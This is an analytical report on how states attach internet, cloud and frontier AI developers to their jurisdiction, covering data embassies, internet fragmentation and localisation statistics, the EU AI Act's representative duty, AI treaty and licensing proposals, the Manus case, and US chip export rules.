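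The measure is useful for comparing remedies for disruption, because a customer who can leave easily has less to fear from being cut off. It works poorly for disclosure, because it puts exposure at zero when β is zero, even though a foreign prosecutor could have copied the data before the customer left. Ruohonen and colleagues put β above 0.9 for most large clouds. They also doubt that anyone can reliably estimate how long a migration takes, which makes the proposal's twelve-month limit look optimistic.

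Domestic ownership is therefore worth the cost mainly for services that a government could not do without for even a few days, or whose data the provider must be able to read. For encrypted archives and routine office work, cheaper precautions give most of the same protection. In a country where the courts do not restrain the government, domestic ownership may even leave users worse off, as the transfer of iCloud accounts in China suggests.

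### Data embassies

All these rules try to keep foreign law away from data at home. With a data embassy, the host state instead agrees to give up some of its power over machines on its own soil. Estonia, which borders Russia and suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, wanted copies of its most important records somewhere an invader could not reach. An ordinary data centre abroad would have put those copies under another country's courts and police.

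In June 2017 Estonia signed a treaty with Luxembourg to protect the servers it keeps in a data centre in Betzdorf. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected area without Estonian permission, and Luxembourg may not search or seize the equipment and data. The two countries borrowed these protections from the law on embassies, but they needed a separate treaty because the 1961 Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations was not written with data centres in mind. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

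Bahrain extended the idea to private customers. Under a 2018 law, data that customers from an approved country store in a Bahraini data centre can remain subject to that country's law and courts. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 with several kinds of data embassy, some for governments and some for companies' customers. A small state that wants to attract data centres can give up jurisdiction to reassure foreign customers who distrust its courts.

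The arrangement protects the data only from the host country. Estonia benefits greatly because it owns the servers. If it rented space from an American cloud company in Betzdorf, Luxembourg would still have to stay out, but an American court could order the company to hand over any data it controlled. The protection also depends on the host keeping its promise, and Estonia chose a fellow member of the EU and NATO. A company that relies on Bahrain's law has less protection, because Bahrain can amend that law alone, while changing the treaty requires Estonia's consent.

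## What fragmentation means and what has been measured

Rules on residence, representatives, data and ownership have all been criticized for breaking up the internet. Breaking up the internet can mean that computers in different countries can no longer reach one another, or only that a company has to sell a different product in each country.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the splitting of a shared network or service into parts that differ by country in reach, rules or supply. Drake, Cerf and Kleinwächter (2016), in *Internet Fragmentation*, a paper for the World Economic Forum, divided it into three kinds:

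- Technical fragmentation is a fault or division in the infrastructure that stops systems from exchanging data fully, or makes the internet work differently from one place to another. With two rival roots, for example, the same domain name could lead to different sites.
- Governmental fragmentation comes from state policies that restrict how people use the internet to create, distribute or obtain information. Examples are website blocking and data localisation.
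- Commercial fragmentation comes from business practices with the same effect, such as a video service that shows a film only to viewers in certain countries.

These categories overlap because the technical one describes what breaks and the other two describe who is responsible. If a government orders internet providers to return a false address for a gambling site, the cause is governmental but the effect is technical, since the name no longer resolves the same way everywhere. The US seizure of bodog.com did not have this effect, because visitors in every country saw the same notice.

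Drake and colleagues do not regard all fragmentation as harmful. A company that puts its internal network behind a firewall, for example, separates it from the open internet for good reason. They also do not count differences between national laws alone as fragmentation, so a duty to appoint a local representative does not qualify if people can still use the service exactly as before.

In *Internet Fragmentation Exists, But Not In the Way That You Think*, the internet governance scholar Mueller objects that most of what people call fragmentation is really "alignment", an attempt to make a global network fit the borders of states. The internet consists of separately run networks, whose operators have always decided whom to connect with and what to let through. But the networks all use the same protocols, the technical standards for addressing and moving data. A network that abandoned these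 would lose contact with almost everyone else, and Mueller expects this loss of contact to defeat any attempt at a technical split.

Mueller thinks that alignment destroys much of the value of a global network. Distinguishing it from fragmentation is still useful, because a growing number of data localisation laws is not evidence that the network itself is splitting. Mueller's prediction that the network will never split is less certain. Past attempts to build national internets have not split it, but no court has yet taken away another country's domain. The D.C. Circuit feared that this kind of shock could lead states to abandon the common root.

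### What each connecting factor can divide

| Connecting factor | What the rule itself can divide | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Seat | Usually nothing, since the provider applies one state's law to everyone | Other states set up a rival root or registry to escape that law (technical) |
| Residence or citizenship | Who may hold a name or buy a service (governmental) | Sellers ignore countries where few customers qualify (commercial) |
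| Local representative | Usually nothing | Providers leave (commercial), or the state blocks those that disobey (governmental, sometimes technical) |
| Location of data | Where providers keep data and whether it may leave (governmental) | Providers leave or build a separate national version (commercial) |
| Ownership | Which companies may supply the service (governmental) | A domestic partner runs a separate version (commercial) |
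| Headquarters of the customer | Which companies may buy the service (governmental) | Providers turn away customers whose status is unclear (commercial) |

Technical fragmentation would come from a state's reaction to another state's power, or from how a state punishes a provider that disobeys, rather than directly from any of these rules. Rules on a provider's seat and representatives determine who answers for a service and can leave the service unchanged. Rules on data and ownership affect how the provider builds and runs the service, so they are more likely to produce different versions of it.

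### Counting the rules

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has counted data localisation measures several times. techUK's *Mapping Data Localisation Measures* puts the 2021 total at 92 measures in 39 countries, with more than half of the measures less than five years old. By early 2023 there were 100 in 40 countries, according to the OECD's *The Nature, Evolution and Potential Implications of Data Localisation Measures*. More than two-thirds of these required local storage and banned sending the data abroad.

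A simple count of measures gives a mild storage rule the same weight as a ban on transferring data abroad. Sweden requires companies to keep their accounting records in the country for seven years but lets them hold copies elsewhere, as the OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) explains. Kazakhstan, by contrast, has banned the transfer of personal data abroad since 2016. The count also depends on drafting, because one country may put into a single law what another spreads over five.

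The count includes only laws that explicitly require local storage or processing. The OECD adopted this definition in *A Preliminary Mapping of Data Localisation Measures* (2022), while acknowledging that no official definition exists. The definition makes the count less subjective but excludes laws that have the same result indirectly. For example, a company that needs official permission for every transfer abroad may keep its data in the country even though no law requires it to.

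The OECD's Digital Services Trade Restrictiveness Index is a broader measure. It gives each country a score from 0 (fully open) to 1 (fully closed), based on rules in five areas: infrastructure, electronic transactions, payments, intellectual property and other barriers, as the OECD describes them. The latest edition, from the OECD (2026), covers 129 countries and shows how many had each type of restriction in 2025:

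| Restriction | Countries |
|---|---:|
| Local presence required to provide services from abroad | 78 |
| Certain data must stay in local storage | 46 |
| Commercial presence required to provide services from abroad | 42 |
| Limits on downloading and streaming, including powers to block websites | 40 |

Commercial presence normally means a branch or subsidiary, while local presence may require only a representative or an address. The two groups may overlap, so adding them together could result in double counting. The number of countries with local storage or processing rules nearly doubled between 2014 and 2025. Over the same period, average scores rose in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region and fell in Africa and the Americas.

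The index records laws, whether or not anyone enforces them. It covers a country's general treatment of foreign suppliers and leaves out any better treatment they receive under trade agreements such as the USMCA. A country can also score high because it lacks laws on privacy or intellectual property, so a high score does not always mean strict regulation. The OECD overlooks this when it concludes that regulation in Africa is three times as tight as in its own members because Africa's average score is almost three times theirs.

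Both measures count rules that could cause fragmentation. Neither shows whether anybody lost access to a service or received a different version of it.

### Estimating the cost

The OECD and WTO, the latter being the World Trade Organization, tried to estimate what data rules cost the world economy. They worked in three steps:

1. They used a gravity model, a standard statistical model of trade between countries, to estimate how exports vary with the digital index. Replacing ordinary safeguards on data transfers with case-by-case permission adds 0.04 to a country's score. They estimated that an increase of this size raises export costs by about 12% for data and information services but less than 2% for computer equipment.
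2. They surveyed businesses online in 2022 and received 85 complete responses from 32 economies. On average, these businesses expected a local storage rule to raise their data management costs by 16%. With a ban on transfers as well, the figure was around 55%.
3. They put these costs into a simulation of the world economy based on 2017 data. They also assumed that privacy safeguards make customers trust foreign sellers more and buy more from them.

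| What every country does | Change in world GDP |
|---|---:|
| Removes its data localisation rules | +0.18% |
| Requires local storage in all sectors but allows transfers | +0.04% |
| Requires local storage and bans transfers in finance, telecoms and IT services | −0.56% |
| Requires local storage and bans transfers in all sectors | −4.63% |

The small gain from universal storage rules arises because countries that now ban transfers would be relaxing their laws. The same publication's summary instead gives a fall of less than 0.1%. Either way, the effect is close to zero because managing data is a small part of most companies' costs. The storage rule raises total costs by less than 0.4% even in the worst-affected of the listed sectors.

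Almost all the estimated damage therefore comes from the transfer bans, which is also where the method is weakest. The gravity model estimates the effect of the whole index, which includes rules on payments and copyright. The OECD and WTO then assign part of that effect to data rules according to their weight in the index. The estimate for transfer bans is too high if payment rules harm trade more than their weight implies, and too low if they harm it less.

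The survey is a weak basis for the storage estimates because it is small and about 30% of the businesses did not know what localisation would cost them. The model also leaves out what a protected domestic industry might gain by growing larger, and any public benefit from letting regulators inspect records. The OECD and WTO present the scenarios as hypothetical and do not claim to measure the cost of existing law precisely. The finding that broad transfer bans cost more than storage rules is more believable than any single percentage.

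Evidence about actual users is scarcer. A 2023 paper by Sun and Trefler, cited by the OECD and WTO, found that adopting AI increased the number of a service's foreign users tenfold. The effect was half as large in countries with strong restrictions on data flows. This is closer to a measure of reach, though such countries may also differ in other ways that discourage foreign services. Neither the paper nor the simulations separate the effects of residence, citizenship or ownership rules.

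### Foreign holders of European domain names

Domain registrations provide a more direct measure of cross-border use, because registries record where their customers are. CENTR, the European registries' association, presented figures at the *ccTLD Market Session* (2026) of the ccNSO, ICANN's organisation for country-code registries. The median share of names held from abroad rose from 9% in 2015 to a peak of 14% in early 2023, and was 13% in January 2026.

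In the typical European registry, foreigners hold a somewhat larger share than they did a decade ago. This counts against the idea that people have generally retreated into their own countries' domains. It does not show that residence conditions are harmless, because the figure combines registries that have them with registries that accept anyone. The median also gives every registry the same weight, whatever its size, so even a large loss in one domain, such as the departure of British holders from .eu, would barely affect it.

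The share can also rise without any new foreign customers if local people let their names lapse. Registered addresses can mislead because a foreign company may hold a name through a local subsidiary or trustee. The figures also don't measure whether people in other countries can open the sites.

### Does local attachment fragment the internet?

The case against local attachment has five steps:

1. Different states attach the same provider to themselves under different rules.
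2. One uniform service cannot satisfy all these rules, or can do so only at a cost that many providers will not accept.
3. Providers will therefore turn away some customers, leave some countries or build separate national versions.
4. Each of these responses divides something that people used to share.
5. Local attachment therefore fragments the internet.

One service can often satisfy every state. A registrar can appoint a representative to receive European evidence orders without changing anything for its customers. If two countries each demand a local copy of the same payment record, the provider can keep two copies. But if both require that the record stay only on their own territory, no design can satisfy both, and the provider has to break one law or refuse the payment.

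The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "the internet" can mean the network or the services people use on it. How much division an attachment causes depends on how the provider responds.

Some rules change only who may buy. A bakery in Nairobi with no connection to Canada cannot register a .ca name, but its customers can open any .ca website, and each name leads to the same place in Kenya as in Canada. The rule divides supply without affecting reach. The bakery can also choose another domain, and Perset and Ypsilanti noted in 2006 that users do this when they don't think their own country's domain is the best option. In the CENTR figures, national domains have a median share of only 49% of the names held in their home markets. Calling this rule fragmentation of the internet is an exaggeration. A limit on who may sell can do more harm where substitutes are scarce, as in the European cloud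 market, where local companies have a small share.

A provider that leaves a market does more damage, though how much depends partly on how open its service was. Email providers share a common standard, so if one stops serving a country, its former customers can open accounts elsewhere and still write to people who stayed with it. If a closed messaging app leaves, its former users lose contact with everyone who uses only that app. Drake and colleagues classify such "walled gardens" as a form of commercial fragmentation, which also becomes a division between countries when a government's rule causes the app to leave.

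There is little evidence on how often providers leave. In the survey by the OECD and WTO, 8% of businesses (about seven) predicted that storage rules combined with transfer bans would keep them out of some markets. A rule that drives a provider out may also fail to achieve its purpose, since the state gains nobody it can hold accountable and its residents lose a service.

The argument is strongest for a separate national version of a service, such as iCloud in China, where Apple transferred accounts to a state-owned company. The transfer split the service and changed who could read people's files. Users could still exchange data with the rest of the world through the same protocols, so Mueller could fairly deny that the network had split.

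Not every separate version has this effect. Amazon offers its European Sovereign Cloud alongside its ordinary service, so customers have an additional option. It could divide the market more sharply if governments required people to use it, or if Amazon withdrew the ordinary service from Europe. The argument therefore applies to rules that force users into a national version, but not to duties that only require a provider to give courts a contact.

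### Division as the price of enforceable law

Defenders of attachment can accept that it causes some division but argue that enforcing law makes some division unavoidable. Countries forbid different things, so a service that works identically everywhere has to apply one country's law to everyone or ignore at least some countries' laws. The seizure of bodog.com kept the domain name system uniform only by applying an American decision everywhere. A foreign government may reasonably prefer a local restriction to that kind of uniformity.

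The economist Eli Noam goes further in a passage reproduced by Drake and colleagues, welcoming a "federated" internet in which networks use different standards and intermediaries, probably cloud companies, connect them. This might preserve communication, but every state would then want power over the intermediaries, which would renew the dispute about attachment.

Mueller, by contrast, would transfer some authority over communications from states to new global institutions, as has already happened with the management of domain names. Hill, in *States, Governance, and Internet Fragmentation*, calls this kind of governance utopian. The history of the domain name system partly supports Hill. ICANN and the regional address registries coordinate across borders, but each is based in a particular country, and American sanctions and Mauritian court orders have applied to them there.

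The simulations also give the defenders some support. The OECD and WTO estimate that world GDP would fall by 0.91% if every country abolished its rules on data transfers but kept its localisation laws, because the loss of customers' trust would outweigh the savings. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the others, but it shows that results from trade economists' models do not always support having no rules.

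But the defence justifies only as much division as enforcement requires, and governments can often enforce their laws with less division. New Zealand lets companies keep business records abroad if they meet conditions on access and integrity. The EU forbids its member states from requiring non-personal data to be kept within their borders, but companies must give national authorities access to it. Such rules work when the authorities have some hold over the company, such as through a representative or local assets.

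A local copy gives the regulator something to seize if the company refuses to cooperate. A ban on sending other copies abroad is harder to justify as an enforcement measure, because it adds little to the regulator's ability to get the data. The ban may offer some protection against foreign governments, but not against US demands under the CLOUD Act if the provider is under American jurisdiction. Most of the localisation measures in the OECD's 2023 count nevertheless included such a ban.

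## Proposals to attach frontier AI developers to states

Some rules and proposals for holding frontier AI developers accountable use a connecting factor already found in domain and cloud law, such as a local representative. Others use origin, the country where engineers created the technology.

| Rule or proposal | Connecting factor | Who has to act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
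| Article 54 of the EU's AI Act | Local representative | Developers from outside the EU that offer general-purpose models there | In force |
| Jurisdictional certification | Seat of the developer and location of its data centres | The home state | Researchers' proposal from 2023 |
| AI safety treaties | Territory | The home state | Researchers' proposals from 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Business in US commerce | Developers of models above a computing threshold | US bill under revision |
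| China's draft export controls | Origin of the technology | Whoever exports it | Draft, with advance registration already required |
| US House chairs' recommendation | Origin of the model | Federal contractors | Recommendation only |

### A representative in the EU

Many EU laws, including those on data protection and medical devices, require foreign businesses to appoint a representative (Friedl 2025). Since August 2025, the AI Act has extended this duty to providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, in writing, before putting a model on the EU market.

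The representative must check that the provider has drawn up the required technical documentation and met its other obligations. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, according to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*. It must also give information to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and cooperate with investigations. The AI Office can write to the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it.

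If the representative has reason to believe that the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This warns the office early but also removes its local contact when it is likely to need one. The representative risks less than its counterpart under the e-Evidence rules, which shares liability with the provider. The AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall only on providers, so a law firm in Dublin could represent a developer in Beijing without risking a share of the developer's fines.

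Developers of open-source models are exempt if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and if they publish its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and information about its design and use. The last paragraph of *Article 54* withdraws this exemption from models that present "systemic risks". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual calculations), so a frontier developer can't avoid the duty by releasing its model as open source.

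Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules itself. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The powers are four months old, so it is too early to know how the Commission would treat a developer that appointed no representative. As under the e-Evidence rules, a fine would have little effect on a developer with no European income, such as one that offers only free downloads.

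### Certifying the home state

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed regulating developers through their home states. Their plan excluded military AI and would have worked as follows:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards and set up national regulators to apply them.
2. A new International AI Organization audits the states, not the companies. It certifies a state that has put the standards into law and is able to enforce them.
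3. The standards could require each state to license the development of large models, the companies that train them and the data centres they use. The paper suggested thresholds of 10^24 operations for a model and 1,000 specialised chips for a data centre. Data centres could not serve unlicensed developers.
4. Certified states refuse to import products that rely on AI from an uncertified state.
5. They also stop exporting chips and other inputs for AI to uncertified states.
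6. In the stricter version of the plan, a state that does not impose these trade limits cannot be certified itself.

If a French hospital wanted to buy diagnostic software from a German company, and the software ran on a model from an uncertified state, France would have to refuse the import. The German company would then have a reason to switch to another model. The original model's developer would lose European customers and would probably press its own government to seek certification.

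Under the sixth step, the most original part of the plan, a state that failed to punish a country for breaking the agreement would lose its own access to the market. This gives states a reason not to leave punishment to others, as they often do because it is expensive and everyone shares the benefit. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that this version would be harder to launch, and that if one large market left, others could follow.

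Trager and colleagues borrowed the design from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from a country that falls short. They also cite research which found that treaties with a trade component are more likely to achieve their aims. But they concede that software is harder to control than physical goods. An aircraft has to land at an airport that the importing state controls, while a model can arrive as a file or be used from a server abroad. The hospital's regulator would have to find out which model the German software used, and the seller might be able to change the model overnight.

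The plan would at least have spared developers from international inspectors in most cases. National regulators would have dealt with companies, which would probably have made it easier for states to protect their laboratories' secrets. A small state without the necessary experts could have asked the international organisation to do the monitoring.

Trager and colleagues also considered making the organisation a private non-profit, modelled on ICANN, because rival powers might not agree on a treaty. But a non-profit would still have to be legally based in some country, and China would have little reason to trust certificates from a body subject to US sanctions law, as ICANN is.

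The proposed organisation for auditing national AI laws does not exist, but some of the laws it would have audited do, including the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024 that obliges its members to address AI's risks to human rights and democracy, but it does not require them to stop trading with states outside it. Countries do restrict exports of advanced chips, but they base those restrictions more on political rivalry than on the quality of the buyer's AI law. The proposed computing threshold is also out of date, as the main American bill now starts at 10^26 operations, a hundred times higher.

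### Treaties on training

More recent treaty proposals focus more on the most dangerous models than on trade in ordinary AI products. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty requiring close oversight of developers above a computing threshold. National AI safety institutes would oversee audits of these developers' models, information security and management, and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

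In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction, proposed a stricter agreement led by the United States and China. Member states would limit the scale of AI training, ban some kinds of research and track AI chips to verify compliance.

Both treaties would cover a developer because of what it does within a member state, regardless of its ownership or size. Neither would directly bind a developer in a state that did not join. The treaties would also need rules for developers that operate in more than one state. If an American company trains a model in a data centre in the Gulf, the United States would be responsible for a duty on companies, and the state hosting the data centre for a duty to track chips. The certification plan would address this by licensing the company and the data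 centre separately. A treaty that covered only one of them would leave a gap whenever the other was in a non-member state.

### Business in the United States

The FRONTIER Act would let the United States regulate developers wherever they are based. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The July text defines a frontier developer as any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (US House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The definition does not depend on where the developer has its headquarters or who owns it, so a Chinese laboratory that sold such a model to Americans would appear to qualify.

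The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets out duties that increase with the developer's size. The size figures cover the previous three years and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report serious safety incidents |
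| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also register, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also accept continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

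On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that independent assessors would work on site at developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in three years, again counting affiliates. It mentions no revenue condition. If the new bill has none, it would cover a heavily funded laboratory with almost no revenue, which the July version would have left in the lowest tier. The outline would also keep state laws that protect people more strongly than the federal law.

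Trahan had not released the full text by late November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Trahan may go ahead alone. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which makes this more realistic than it was in July.

The July bill would apply to foreign developers but does little to ensure that it could be enforced against them. The summary lists no requirement to keep an office, an agent or assets in the United States, so a foreign developer with no American income could ignore even a fine of $10 million a day.

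### Manus moves to Singapore

China has gone furthest to hold on to a company that left. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as research or software development with little supervision. Xiao Hong founded its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in China in 2022. In the summer of 2025, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its Chinese operations, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* reports that the move helped Manus raise money from American investors and gave it access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On 29 December, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion.

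China's commerce ministry announced on 8 January 2026 that it would examine the deal, as reported in Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March the authorities called Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026). Meta said the deal was legal and that it expected a good outcome. On 27 April China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, prohibited foreign investment in Manus and told the parties to withdraw from the deal. The order was one line long, according to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026).

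By June, Meta had cut Manus's employees off from its internal systems. Manus's early investors were planning to buy it back for $2 billion, and Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus became independent again on 1 September, with its founders still in charge. Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione* (2026) reports that Manus deleted some account data created since the sale, after giving users until 23 August to download a copy.

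The legal basis for the order is not entirely clear, because the agency published no detailed reasons. It acted through its office for reviewing the security of foreign investment, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). That suggests China still regarded Manus as a Chinese business, despite its seat abroad. O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity.

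A second possible ground is technology export. Liu Anbang, a Chinese lawyer quoted in Yicai Global's *China Orders Meta to Unwind USD2 Billion Takeover of AI Startup Manus*, said a company can export technology by transferring staff or sharing code. On this view, Manus may have broken the law by moving to Singapore without a licence, months before the sale to Meta.

Chinese officials could not enforce the order in Singapore or California, but they had leverage over the founders, who were in China, as Russia had over Google's executive in Moscow. Unlike that executive, Xiao and Ji ran the business. Meta also had a reason to cooperate because Chinese companies buy roughly a tenth of its advertising. The published facts do not show whether the leverage over the founders or Meta's advertising revenue mattered more.

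An order of this kind can return a company to its former owners, but the buyer's engineers keep what they learned in the months after the sale. This order would also have been much harder to enforce if the founders had stayed in Singapore. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on Chinese founders and investors who had relied on moving to Singapore. Some will presumably keep their companies in China, as the government wants. Others may start their companies abroad, before they have created any technology that China could claim.

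### How the other rules treat a move

Manus is an imperfect test of rules for frontier developers because it built its product on other companies' models. Neither Article 54 nor the FRONTIER Act would have covered it unless it had trained a large enough model of its own. China's order did not depend on how much computing power Manus had used.

A frontier developer that moved from San Francisco to Singapore would still need a representative under Article 54 of the AI Act, because it would still be outside the EU. If it moved to Paris, it would no longer need one, but its other duties under the AI Act would stay the same. The FRONTIER Act would still apply after either move for as long as the developer did business in the United States. To escape either law, the developer would have to leave the market that law covers, which would usually cost more than complying.

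Certification is more vulnerable to developers relocating. A developer that moved to an uncertified state would lose customers and access to chips. But it could choose the most lenient certified state, as shipowners choose a flag, and only the international organisation's audits would stop governments from competing for developers through leniency. The treaty proposals are weaker against a move to a non-member state unless they add trade penalties. Even so, the developer would need a new site for its training runs, and a data centre with tens of thousands of chips is much harder to move than a head office.

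### Controls based on origin

China has since proposed a more general way to control technology that leaves the country. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not giving foreign customers access through a website, app or programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

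These rules apply to the technology, so the exporter's nationality and later changes of ownership matter less. A company in Manus's position would probably have to deal with the ministry before moving its code, instead of learning after a sale that the government objected. That is fairer to founders and buyers, provided the final list makes clear what it covers. The rules are also limited in aim, since they exempt online access. Foreigners can use a powerful Chinese model online, though a Chinese company may need permission to install it on a server abroad.

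On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In their report, described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), they name Airbnb and DoorDash among the companies that use such models and warn that removing the models later would take years. The chairs will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January, so the recommendation needs new sponsors or support from the White House.

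The ban would put the duty on contractors, which the government can already punish by ending their contracts, and would not make any Chinese developer answerable to the United States. This makes it easier to enforce than a fine on a laboratory in Beijing, but the ban would have to define "Chinese". Under Meta, Manus was a Singapore-based company with Chinese founders, an American owner and access to American models. A rule based on where the founders began would exclude its product, but a rule based on the underlying model might not. These results could be reversed for an American company that downloads a Chinese model and trains it further.

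### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with suitable machines can run or alter the model without contacting the developer. A government therefore has most influence before publication. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, releasing weights can count as a substantial modification, which would require the developer to publish a new report on the model's risks. The certification plan would require a licence to release weights. China's draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports and exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers.

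That exemption is sensible, because no order to the developer can recall copies that others have already downloaded. The European Commission could make a provider withdraw its model from the EU market, and the provider could take down its download page, but a company in Milan that had saved the file could keep using it. An American emergency order would have the same weakness, since it would restrict the developer and not the people who already have the weights.

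Responsibility is also harder to assign when someone else changes the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training's computing power, but removing a model's safeguards takes far less. The American bill counts both the original training and later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) towards its threshold. It is unclear whether this would make a small company that fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model a frontier developer. If so, the law could reach thousands of users who do not know it applies to them; otherwise, nobody may have to report on the altered version.

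The trade limits in the certification plan would help little here, because a free download involves no sale for customs officers or financial regulators to stop. Trager and colleagues noted that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating one, so many users would stay below the proposed threshold of 1,000 chips.

Of these measures, only the House chairs' recommendation would work mainly after release, because it requires nothing from the developer. It would still depend on contractors knowing which models they use. A contractor may buy a coding tool from an American supplier without learning that the supplier built it on Chinese weights, and the supplier may have changed the model enough to make its origin hard to detect. The government could require suppliers to disclose the model and punish false disclosures, as it can with other parts of a product. This would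 protect federal systems to some extent, but it would not restrain a criminal who had downloaded the same model.

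## Rules that attach compute customers to states

A developer can train a frontier model on chips rented over the internet, so a government that stops it from buying chips achieves little if renting remains easy. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has tried to control such rentals through the supply of chips. Companies that send advanced chips to a foreign data centre must find out who uses the centre, and they may need a licence if enough of its computing power goes to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

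### From customer checks to export controls

Banks have to identify their customers and report suspicious ones. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). The US government would set a threshold of computing power high enough to exempt almost everyone except frontier developers. Providers would identify customers above the threshold, keep records and report those that seemed high-risk. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power or cut it off at any time.

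In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify the identities of their foreign customers and of those customers' ultimate owners. Both would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI reporting duty.

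The same month, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, issued a far more ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the Diffusion Rule. It covered advanced chips worldwide and the unpublished weights of some advanced models. It put countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies could get chips fairly freely, while most other countries faced a national limit.

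The Diffusion Rule also depended on where companies were headquartered. An American cloud company with the broadest approval would have had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and could have put no more than 7% in any one country outside the top tier. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a cloud provider was also supposed to treat helping to train a controlled model as a warning sign if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent was outside a listed group of countries.

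Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule. Shortly before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS warned instead that supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military use. The November 2026 rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule.

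An older control, in force since November 2023, requires suppliers to have a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The BIS regulation gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated the point in May. The rule clearly covered a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary that bought chips, but it was much less clear whether it covered one that rented them, because the buyer was then the data centre.

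National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of advanced AI chips, and that data centres in the region sold computing power to companies in China. Some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China, so the import figures do not show how much computing power Chinese companies rented.

### What section 744.24 requires

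BIS released the new rule on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies while the agency collects comments. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The main new provision, section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre under these conditions:

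1. The data centre is outside the United States.
2. It provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the total processing performance of the chips added together.
3. The access is "to or for" companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo. These include China, Russia and Iran.
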